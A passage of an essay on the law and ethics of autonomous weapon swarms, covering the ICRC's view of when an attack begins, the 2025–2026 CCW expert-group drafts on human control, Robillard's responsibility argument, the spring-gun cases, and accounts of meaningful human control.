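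The ICRC gives two reasons for treating launch as the start of the attack. The first is that humans must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. The second is a precedent in the law on mines, where an amended protocol to the CCW (a treaty restricting particular conventional weapons) applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

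The position avoids the gap in the middle column, but it means that whether a launch started an attack becomes clear only later. If the swarm finds nothing and comes down on its fallback point, no attack ever began. This is odd but does little practical harm, since the planners have to make the same assessments either way.

The ICRC also holds that a human, not the weapon, always makes the decision to launch and carry out the attack. Someone who treats the mission as a single attack could agree, but the two views differ on how much the launch decision has to cover. For the ICRC, the commander must make sure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for every reasonably foreseeable change.

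With three known targets, the commander can manage this by considering what might change around the radar, the launcher and the truck over six hours. But if the swarm searches for launchers among the 200 vehicles in the district described earlier, any of them could trigger a strike. Taken literally, the ICRC's standard forbids that search, because the swarm will mistake some civilian vehicles for launchers, and no commander can make a strike on a crane truck lawful by approving it in advance. Lawyers generally don't treat a reasonable mistake as a breach, so someone would still have to decide how low the error rate must be.

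This is why the ICRC says the assessment is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that nobody programmed into the individual drones, and users can predict them only as a range of probabilities. The ICRC especially doubts that a commander could anticipate such a swarm's effects. It concludes that complex swarms that rely on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore illegal in all circumstances.

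Uncertainty becomes a legal problem when it is about which object the weapon will strike. A 0.6 chance of destroying the radar raises no legal problem of its own, since every weapon misses sometimes. An auction over a fixed list of targets limits uncertainty about what will be struck to the targets on the list, but a trained policy that finds its own targets has no such limit.

### Whether control can come before the target

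CCW member states have debated autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and their Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting possible rules. On 28 May 2025 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law of war always requires direct human control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgement and control "in a more indirect manner", for instance beforehand.

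*Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany all said direct control is not always necessary. Germany said that people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects a target. France came closest to describing the swarm's planners, saying that people should exercise control when they define the system's operational framework, which could include the rules of engagement and the mission parameters, with limits on time, space and objectives. A weapon's compliance with the law would then depend on the quality of that framework.

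But France also said that the operator must be able to monitor the system's reliability during deployment, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon when feasible. A swarm that has lost contact can still follow the rules its planners loaded, but nobody can monitor it. France's position therefore supports relying on preloaded rules, but not leaving the swarm unmonitored.

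Human Rights Watch gave the opposite answer. It said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because circumstances change quickly and someone has to judge at that time whether the civilian harm is excessive. On the ICRC's reading, the time of attack includes the launch, so a commander could claim to exercise control "at the time of attack" by assessing everything before take-off. The words "not long before" rule that out for a six-hour mission. The objection is to the delay between the judgement and the strike, so it applies however lawyers define an attack.

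The United States said that human control is not a legal requirement, because no treaty or customary rule requires it. It added that states interpret terms such as "human control" differently, and that control of a weapon is one of several ways to comply with the law. It wanted the group to spell out the existing rules and practical measures for following them. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed that control is not a separate requirement, but the United Kingdom said it is essential for compliance.

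Protocol I never mentions control of a weapon, which strengthens the American position. But it gives duties to the people who plan and decide on attacks, and a state that rejects the word "control" still needs someone to perform equivalent duties. Under the US argument, a commander must show sound judgement about the expected effects, but may not need any power over the drones after launch.

South Africa proposed distinguishing judgement, meaning deciding when, how and under what conditions to use a weapon, from control, meaning directly operating it so that a person oversees the targeting process. It wanted any text to name both responsibilities. When a swarm is out of contact, a commander has exercised judgement but nobody is exercising control. South Africa's wording would make that gap explicit, while Germany's would partly close it, since Germany argued that humans control the algorithms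 and operations and so apply their judgement through the chain of command.

### The draft text from December 2025 to September 2026

The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of talks. Digital Watch's 2025 summary, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, lists among the draft's elements a prohibition on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The wording was softer by 18 December, the date of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which says that such judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should ensure" it through a list of measures.

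One measure is to ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Other measures prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, confine it to a defined perimeter, and restrict it to military objects. The weapon must also allow deactivation in good time "and/or" contain a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

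The invented mission could satisfy all of this. The orders limit the drones to three types of target, one valley, six hours and four engagements. The drones bid with the values they were given and cannot alter them, and a timer disables any drone still flying at the end. Because of the "and/or", nobody needs a working link. But the draft sets no maximum for any of the limits, so a planner could also allow six hundred engagements over a week across a whole province. The only real restriction is that someone must still be able to anticipate the effects.

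The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists further versions of the draft dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026. The July version no longer contained the restriction to military objects. In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty but asked for two additions.

The ICRC wanted a ban on weapons triggered by people, including any whose target profile represents a person. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being lawful targets at any time. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying passengers again by the time the weapon strikes.

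In the invented mission, this restriction would allow attacks on the radar, the launcher and an army supply truck, but not on a lorry that the army had borrowed from a grocer. The drone's camera might not be able to distinguish the truck from the lorry. The restriction would also have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which could have been a military target only because of how someone was using it. The ICRC's argument is sound for a swarm out of contact, since a radar's legal status seldom changes in six hours.

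Delegates argued over the text in the group's last session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one debate, the chair had changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel said it had objected to the old phrase because some readers might take it to mean continuous human control over a weapon in operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

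Another wording, which Singapore linked to proposals from Ireland, would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". This would have ruled out a swarm that loses contact. Singapore objected that the wording contradicted the idea of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. The short warning time is a good reason to exempt air defence, but it has little to do with a swarm hunting a radar for six hours. The people overseeing that swarm have plenty of time to act but no link to the drones, because they chose to send them where the enemy was jamming.

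The "number of engagements" had also disappeared from the draft, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked to restore it. The ICRC rejected the view that it only repeated other limits. Limiting the number would have mattered in the invented mission, because adding a fifth drone was enough to bring the truck into the attack. On the ICRC's reading, each engagement is also a separate attack that the launch decision has to cover, so a commander who approves forty engagements in one launch has to be able to answer for forty attacks.

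States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. Canada said the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations. The ICRC insisted that all of them apply to every autonomous weapon, although it acknowledged that the draft set no maximum area or time.

The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of the session. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a way to work past a deadline without formally missing it, and official accounts give the date as 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. It adds that the final text still affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with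 the law. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that removed references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The loss of the predictability requirement matters most for a swarm. In August the ICRC had treated that requirement as complementing the draft's ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Without the requirement, a state can say that its commander anticipated the effects, and other states have less basis for objecting if the commander could not explain how the software would choose targets.

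Delegations interpreted the agreed words differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated on the last day that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. At a meeting the following week, covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria regretted that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, but called the report a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia also welcomed the report, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", fits these differences.

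### Named targets, kinds of target and the "semi-autonomous" label

The group's 2024 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage a target without further intervention by an operator. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed that wording. Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United States later wanted to add "identify", and the December 2025 draft did so. Austria had objected that, with the extra word, the description would cover only one of the chair's five examples of loitering munitions, which circle while they wait for a target. Adding "identify" would make no difference to the drones in the invented mission, because they match sensor readings to a target profile and so identify targets on any definition.

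The December draft adds that a weapon still fits the description when a human sets "the parameters of the target(s)". A commander therefore couldn't take a swarm outside the rules by pointing to the priority list and engagement criteria loaded before launch. On 4 September the chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class still fits the description.

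If the commander's orders name the radar, launcher and truck in last night's photographs, people have chosen the targets and the swarm only divides them up. If the orders cover any launcher in the valley, people have chosen a kind of target and the software chooses which launcher to attack. The same drones can fly either mission, but the chair also said that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose. A swarm that could search for launchers may therefore count as autonomous even when its orders name three particular vehicles.

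American policy uses a similar distinction but bases it on what the weapon is intended to do. When the Air Force tested Golden Horde, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator had selected. A weapon that could select and engage targets by itself once activated was autonomous. The Air Force said the bombs were semi-autonomous because of limits on their behavior, but those limits don't show whether a human operator had selected the targets, as the definition requires.

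The label fits part of the May 2021 test, when a ground station sent the bombs a new target in flight. Whether it fits the December 2020 flight depends on what the mission planner loaded. If the planner entered particular objects, the software only ranked and divided targets that a person had picked, but if the planner entered kinds of target, the software selected the targets itself. The pop-up target of February 2021 is the hardest to reconcile with the label, because a person could have selected it individually only by knowing beforehand where it would appear, though the test staff may well have known. The Air Force did not discuss what the targets were, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

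A bomb could be semi-autonomous under the American definition because of what its planners intended, yet autonomous under the UN description because of what its software could do. A planner can move a swarm from one American category to the other by changing the orders, without changing any code.

### The two-year mandate

The group's report went to the CCW's five-yearly review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including a majority of the convention's parties (70). But the convention works by consensus. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel had indicated they would oppose binding rules, and that Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead.

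The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A News reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding text was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, as 163 states had urged in a General Assembly committee the month before.

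The December 2025 draft uses the word "attack" several times without defining it. If the experts leave the word undefined in a binding protocol, that protocol could limit a swarm to one valley, six hours and four engagements, and lawyers would still disagree about whether the swarm's commander had decided on one attack or four.

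## The argument that choosing the function is deciding the attacks

A commander accused of leaving life-and-death choices to a swarm can answer that the drones only applied a function that people had written and loaded, so those people decided on every attack, whether lawyers count one attack or four. If that is right, the strikes are still human decisions when the swarm loses its radio link.

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, defends something close to this answer. He argues that an autonomous weapon is either an agent or a social institution in physical form. An agent would be responsible for what it does, and it might also have rights, so that switching it off could wrong it. If the weapon is not an agent, the people who designed and deployed it are responsible, to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted otherwise. Robillard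 thinks his opponents' idea of a machine that makes real decisions but isn't responsible for them is incoherent. He argues mainly against the "responsibility gap", the philosopher Robert Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of the harm these weapons do.

In *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), an essay for The New York Times, Robillard asks readers to imagine people carrying out the exact steps of a weapon's software by hand. In the invented mission, four clerks could work out the gains of 6.0, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.44 in pencil and pass slips of paper around until they agreed which drone goes where. Nobody would think that the slips of paper had decided anything. For Robillard, software is the same procedure run on a machine. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) likewise treats such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made,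 and *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that they "inherit their goals from us".

All this supports the claim that the machine decides nothing. It doesn't yet follow that a person decided on each attack, because nobody may have. An avalanche decides nothing, and nobody else decides whom it buries. To reach the commander's answer, the argument needs four premises:

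1. The function and the facts together determine every attack.
2. Whoever fixes the function intends whatever satisfies it.
3. Intending attacks under a general description is deciding on the particular ones.
4. The person who decided had the knowledge that law and morality require.

### Whether the function and the facts settle every attack

The software in the invented mission always computes the same plan from the same numbers, but some of those numbers come from sensors. Suppose each drone uses its camera to estimate its chance of destroying the truck, and the estimates average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The last drone switches from the launcher to the truck when its estimate exceeds 0.72, which happens on about one flight in fifteen. Glare on a lens can therefore determine whether a drone attacks the truck and its driver, even though the commander's values are the same on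 every flight.

Chance can also decide between tied targets. If the swarm finds two launchers worth 6 each and has one drone left, both score 3.6. The software might choose whichever it stored first, so which crew is attacked could depend on the direction a drone searched first. Radio delays can change the plan even without a tie. With the list-merging method of Mammadov and colleagues, if jamming stops the bidding after the first round, a drone that would have moved to the launcher in the second stays assigned to the truck.

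A defender of the argument can reply that glare, storage order and message delays are facts too, and together with the function they do determine each attack. But in roulette the speeds of the wheel and the ball determine where the ball lands, and the croupier who spins them did not choose the number. The planner did decide that a surer hit should count for more, but nobody decided that the launcher seen first should be attacked. That rule exists only so that the software gives some answer.

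The planner can still be the cause of an attack when chance plays a part in it. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) discusses the Red Cross's guidance on when civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Under that guidance, someone who lays a mine can directly cause the harm it does, even though that harm depends partly on chance and may come much later.

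When a policy is trained, the planner chooses a reward and the training produces the function. A second training run with the same reward could produce a network that attacks the launcher where the first attacked the truck. A reader of Robillard's blog post *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) raised a related objection, that when people program a weapon to learn and then to fire based on what it has learned, the connection between their actions and the outcome becomes "very thin". Robillard doubts that complexity turns such a machine into an agent, though he concedes he could be wrong, in which case its decisions would be its own. But the objection holds even if the machine is not an agent, because nobody knew which function the training had produced.

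Saito and colleagues propose a property called "goal-specification granularity", meaning how much of the operative decision-making a person has fixed by launch. They wrote about civilian hackers who give an AI system a broad goal and leave it to find the steps. On their five-level scale, a swarm with three listed targets worth 10, 6 and 2 would presumably fall near the fixed end, and a policy trained to "suppress air defences" near the open end. So the premise holds in a limited form for a written function. The people who wrote and loaded it fixed which attack would follow from each set of readings and messages, but they didn't know which set would arrive.

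### Whether the planner intends what the function selects

If the captain means to enter 2 for the truck but types 20, the first drone on the truck gains 12 and the second gains 4.8, so two drones attack the truck, one attacks the radar and one attacks the launcher. The captain set the function, but it produced attacks that nobody wanted. A missing goal or a bad proxy can have the same effect without a typing error.

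Robillard accepts that a weapon's output may not match the intentions of the people who built and used it. He replies that all collective action has this problem, and in the newspaper essay he compares it to the Challenger disaster and the BP oil spill. The comparison supports his claim about responsibility, since people could fairly blame those who launched the shuttle. But nobody decided to destroy it. If a swarm's mistakes are like the loss of Challenger, people can be responsible for an attack that none of them decided on.

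It is also unclear whose intention counts. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes a chain of 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack, and concludes that there is no single moral decision maker. In the invented mission, the commander ranked the targets, the captain gave them values, a technician estimated the chances of a kill and a programmer chose how to break ties. A commander who approves the list without knowing that the truck is added to the attack at a value of 2.4 has not formed an intention about that.

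A planner can also foresee a result without intending it, and philosophers who defend the doctrine of double effect hold that this difference matters morally. In the example of the house beside the launcher, the function subtracts 4 points per expected death. If a drone destroyed the launcher and the family was unhurt, the attack would have achieved everything it was meant to. The deaths would serve no purpose in the plan and would lower the attack's score, so the planner doesn't intend them, and the premise as written is false.

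But the planner still made a decision about the family. They chose 4 points per death, knowing that at 8 the swarm would not have attacked the launcher. People decide on the harm they knowingly accept as well as the harm they intend, so the premise is more plausible if it covers both.

A planner can accept or refuse a risk only if they know about it. If the software sometimes mistakes other vehicles for launchers, a planner who never learned how often this happens has not accepted that risk, though perhaps they should have asked. The premise therefore holds for the targets the planner meant the function to pick and the harm they knew it would allow, but not for errors or harm they did not foresee.

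### Some launcher and this launcher

A commander may want to destroy a particular launcher, seen last night in an orchard, or may want one fewer launcher in the valley, no matter which. If the drones destroy a launcher by the river and leave the one in the orchard alone, they achieve only the second aim.

If four drones search a valley that contains seven launchers, and each attacks a different one, they could attack any of 35 sets of four. The commander decided that the swarm would attack one of those sets, but the order of the search, the weather and the software determined which one. An order to destroy every launcher in the valley, with enough drones to do it, would be different because the commander would want each particular launcher destroyed.

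The best support for the premise comes from ordinary administration. A parliament that sets a flat income tax of 20% has settled that a woman with a taxable income of 30,000 pounds owes 6,000, even though it has never heard of her. The clerk who calculates her tax decides nothing, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody decided what she owes. If a swarm only does arithmetic, its commander seems to have settled its attacks in the same way.

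But the tax applies to everyone with an income, while the function picks four of seven launchers. The taxpayer and the tax office can also check and dispute her income, and she can get her money back after a mistake. A drone labels something in a blurred picture a launcher, and the people in the picture cannot appeal. The tax example shows that a general decision can settle particular cases when applying it is mechanical. It supports the argument less when the hard part is deciding what the rule covers.

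Armies have long given orders that cover people nobody has identified, and comparing a few of them shows what a general decision leaves open:

| Order | What a person fixes | What remains open | Who can still hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery barrage on a map square | The place and the time | Who is there and where each shell lands | Nobody, for the short time that the shells are in the air |
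| Standing order to sentries | The rule and the place | Who comes, and whether the rule fits them | The sentry |
| Landmine | The place and the trigger weight | Who steps on it, perhaps years later | Nobody |
| Swarm searching for launchers | The kinds of target, their values, the area and the hours | Which objects it attacks, and when | Nobody, beyond the limits loaded before launch |

An officer who orders forty shells onto a map square may not know the name of anyone there, but most people would still say that the officer decided to attack whoever was in the square. A decision to attack in war therefore does not require a particular person in mind, which supports the argument. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether an autonomous weapon or a human kills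 a combatant. They ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons also apply to long-distance weapons that people guide.

But the officer who orders a barrage can study the square beforehand and judge everything in it. Protocol I also limits how much one judgement can cover, by forbidding a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. The commander of a searching swarm may have studied the whole valley, but the judgement about what is at any one spot comes from the software.

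A standing order is closer to a swarm's function. Suppose an officer tells sentries to shoot anyone who crosses the wire after dark without giving the password. If a sentry shoots a lost child, people will ask why he didn't look first, because they assume the order left part of the decision to him rather than deciding every shooting in advance.

If a drone replaces the sentry, nobody makes that part of the decision. Robillard can fairly say that the drone doesn't make it. But the officer didn't make it earlier either, because the order and the officer's thoughts are the same whether a sentry or a drone guards the wire.

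*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives a gentler example, in which a commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to "prioritise concealment over speed". The vehicle must notify the commander if a route change adds more than 5% to the expected travel time. The commander leaves the details to the vehicle. That is a real decision, but it is a decision to accept whatever the vehicle does within limits, including the risk of actions that nobody directed, and the commander expects to hear when the limits no longer fit. A swarm out of contact can keep to its limits but can't tell the commander that they no longer fit.

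Landmines show that the premise has an implausible consequence. Saito and colleagues describe the person who lays a mine as having encoded the operative decisions into a device that carries them out later. Robillard uses mines to argue that autonomous weapons are not new, since a mine also "selects" its victims once a person has activated it. Suppose a soldier lays a mine in 1990 and a child born in 1995 steps on it in 2003. If intending attacks under a general description meant deciding on the particular ones, the soldier would have decided to kill that child five years before the child was born. The soldier may well be to blame for the death, but we can say so without claiming that he decided in 1990 to kill that child.

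A general intention amounts to a decision to make particular attacks when the commander has identified the targets, or has ordered everything of one kind destroyed in a place they know well. Otherwise the commander has decided on a rule, and each attack is an instance of it.

### Whether the planner knew enough

Even a clear decision to attack a particular truck may not be the decision that law and morality require. Article 57 of Protocol I requires attackers to check the target and weigh the harm, and both tasks depend on facts that may not yet exist at launch.

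Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published the best-known philosophical argument that a weapon following rules cannot exercise moral judgement. As *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) explains it, a weapon could do so only if someone could reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles. They argue that nobody can, relying on moral philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote that cases would always turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

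Suppose the supply truck has stopped at a flooded ford and its driver is pulling a family out of a sinking car. A soldier watching would probably hold fire, although no rule of engagement mentions such a case. A programmer could add an exception for vehicles that are helping civilians, but the next truck might be carrying civilians as human shields. Each exception needs further exceptions, and McDowell argues that the list has no end.

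Robillard replies that the weapon doesn't need moral judgement if people exercised theirs beforehand. This answers Purves and colleagues' argument about the machine but moves the difficulty to the planner, whose judgement affects the truck only through the function. If nobody can write moral judgement down as rules, the function will omit part of the planner's judgement, and the weapon will fire at the ford when the planner would have held fire.

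Philosophical Disquisitions doubts that anyone can prove moral judgement is uncodifiable, and suggests that machine learning might avoid the problem by inferring principles from many sample cases. If that worked, the judgement about the ford would come from a statistical model rather than the planner. The suggestion may answer Purves and colleagues' objection to autonomous weapons, but it does not support the claim that a human decided on each attack.

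The blog also compares a hypothetical soldier who understands morality but picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a hypothetical weapon that understands nothing but picks the wrong one 5% of the time. Over 200 attacks, the soldier would make 40 mistakes and the weapon 10. Avoiding those 30 mistakes is a serious reason to use the weapon, and Purves and colleagues concede some of its force. They answer that the ethics of war requires combatants to act for the right moral reasons. Even if one rejects that answer, a lower error rate doesn't show that a person decided the attacks.

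The uncodifiability claim implies that no list of rules covers every case, but it weakens as the mission narrows. A planner may need to cover only one radar on a bare hill at night, where surprises can still happen but few would change a reasonable officer's mind. Many more surprises are possible with a truck on a public road, so the function is less likely to reflect what the planner would have thought.

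The planner's information also goes out of date. Suppose that each hour there is a 5% chance of an event that would make the commander spare the truck, such as its crew surrendering, and a 1% chance of one that would make the commander spare the radar. After six hours, the chance that the commander would no longer want the attack is about 26% for the truck and 6% for the radar. An expiry time of one hour for the truck would limit that chance to 5%, but the swarm could not attack the truck later.

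Better sensors can't solve this problem. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, shows that when a rule requires several sensors to agree, the evidence behind a decision is as old as the oldest report it needs. In his model, if three similar sensors each report once a minute, at unrelated times and with a ten-second delay, the evidence is on average 25 seconds old when one report is enough and 55 seconds old when the rule needs all three. The commander's judgement that the truck is worth attacking resembles one more required report, sent only at launch, so an attack six hours later relies on a six-hour-old judgement even if the sensor data is only a few seconds old.

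*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a way to build legal controls into AI systems, accepts this kind of ageing within limits. Under its proposal, a system without communications works from its last snapshot, and only within set bounds of validity. But the commander and the legal officer still judge proportionality and which targets are military or civilian. A swarm out of contact can therefore use only the conclusions they reached before the link went down.

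The case for requiring a later human review is that people might change their minds. MacIntosh, a philosopher who defends autonomous weapons, describes the objection that the moment of impact is "the last reconsideration moment", so having no human decide then abdicates responsibility. But a person who reconsiders may do so badly. *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) defends delegating even the enforcement of law to machines, partly because people are biased.

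*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) makes the strongest case for deciding in advance. Hospitals follow advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. Devitt proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons. Authorised people would write these with expert advice and without time pressure. They would first watch the system in simulations, slowed down if it acts faster than people can think and sped up if it acts over many hours. For a swarm, they would see how results vary over many runs before setting its limits.

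This is a good answer to the assumption that a later decision is always a better one. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, while a lawyer reviewing the battery's criteria beforehand, with more time, might have noticed that they were too broad. The medical comparison is limited, however, because a patient's directive covers only their own body, while a commander's also affects other people, such as a family in a house the drones attack. A doctor at the bedside can also ask whether the directive fits what has happened, but no one accompanies the drones to do this. Devitt also does not say what such a directive would have to contain to be lawful.

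The planner can therefore have the required knowledge for fixed military objects in a quiet place over a short period. The premise holds less well as targets move more, more civilians are nearby, and the drones fly longer.

### The shotgun in the farmhouse

Robillard might accept all these limits and reply that people are still accountable for what the swarm does. An American case about a trap in an empty house supports him, but it also shows why being accountable for an injury is different from having decided on it.

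In June 1967, after about ten years of break-ins, Edward and Bertha Briney set a shotgun in their unoccupied farmhouse in Iowa. They tied it to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later, Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and destroyed much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971).

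The court relied on the rule that an owner may not do with a device what the owner could not lawfully do in person. It quoted an earlier US Supreme Court decision that such an injury is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it". The quotation compares the justification for the two acts, but it doesn't imply that Briney had singled out Katko, and Katko didn't have to prove this.

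The Brineys did make one decision that affected him. They lowered the barrel, which was Bertha's idea, so the shot hit his leg and not his stomach. A planner who adjusts a penalty likewise changes how badly some unknown person will suffer. Edward Briney testified that he didn't intend to injure anyone, and the dissenting judge, Larson, thought the jury should have had to decide whether the couple meant to shoot an intruder or only to frighten one. The case therefore shows that a court could hold the owners liable without asking whether they had decided on this victim, but not that a person can set a deadly trap without making any decision about its victims.

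Another case that the court listed distinguishes more clearly between being liable for a shooting and having decided on it. The owner of a shoe repair shop in Virginia set a spring gun that killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door. The court cited it among cases of criminal liability, although the owner need not have decided to shoot a policeman. Under Iowa's later criminal law, set out in the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), setting a trap that is meant for a person and can seriously injure one is an offence even if no one triggers it.

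Don Ceballos wired a pistol to his garage doors, and it shot an unarmed 16-year-old in the face. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California upheld his conviction for assault. The court reasoned that an owner who is present may realise that deadly force isn't necessary, whereas such devices are "without mercy or discretion". It also refused to excuse an owner whose trap happens to catch someone he could lawfully have shot, because guilt would then depend on luck. Similarly, if the truck attacked by the swarm turns out to have been carrying rockets, its destruction may have been fortunate, but that doesn't show that the planner judged the attack properly.

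These cases concern homeowners who could not lawfully shoot a thief, whereas soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers without warning, so the cases do not show that swarms are unlawful. Responsibility can also be harder to establish than it was in Iowa. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) considers commanders who might face trial under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It reports that, according to the leading authority, a commander's knowledge of what a weapon could do is not enough to show that the commander should have known what it would do. Holding the state responsible is easier, because the officials who authorise the weapon are organs of the state.

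Robillard's argument therefore works best for responsibility, the subject he chose. Choosing a function makes people answerable for what follows even when they did not decide on the particular attack. The stronger conclusion, that choosing the function is deciding the attacks, also holds for some missions. If the commander has named the radar, the launcher and the truck, has seen what the written function would do with them, and launches shortly before the strikes, those attacks are the commander's decisions in nearly the same sense as if pilots had flown the drones. If the swarm instead spends six hours looking for launchers, the commander has decided on a rule and on the harm they knew it would allow, but nobody has decided which crews the swarm will kill.

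## Which pre-launch choices amount to a decision: five test cases

Most missions fall somewhere between a quick strike on named targets and a long search for anything of a given kind. Philosophers and policy researchers have tried to describe how much "meaningful human control" a person needs over a weapon. Three of their accounts allow for degrees of control and help to classify particular missions.

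### Three accounts of control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies a theory of free will to people and machines acting together. According to the theory, developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with severe agoraphobia may know that a stranger outside needs help and still be unable to go out, so the process that keeps them indoors doesn't respond to reasons.

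They derive two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and hold off if its users had reason to. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it may do and that others may rightly blame them for it. A drunk driver's crash similarly traces back to the decision to drink. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a later paper, treats tracking as a matter of degree, so people have more control over a system when it responds better to their reasons.

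In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is one that a person acts on, and a normative reason is one that really counts for or against the act. If a commander cares nothing for the family in the house beside a launcher and sets the penalty per expected death to zero, a swarm that attacks the launcher follows the commander's motivating reasons but ignores a strong normative reason against the attack. Veluwenkamp argues that control requires tracking normative reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly makes an unlawful attack with a weapon that can't comply with the law of war controls that weapon and is therefore guilty. Their view seems better for settling who decided on an attack, since a person can decide to attack despite strong normative reasons against it.

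Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking does little to show who is responsible if normative reasons are the same for everyone, as many consequentialists believe. In the example, if everyone has the same reason to spare the family, a swarm that responds to that reason isn't responding to the commander in particular.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from how armed forces already use weapons and require operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and operators must be trained to control it. Someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on hardly controls it. Horowitz and Scharre don't require a way to call the weapon back, because people have always used weapons that can't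 be called back, such as thrown rocks.

In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argued against a single standard for all weapons. They want control to prevent unlawful attacks, keep someone accountable and leave decisions about people's lives to moral agents. They rank control on five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
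2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks by itself, following goals that people set beforehand.

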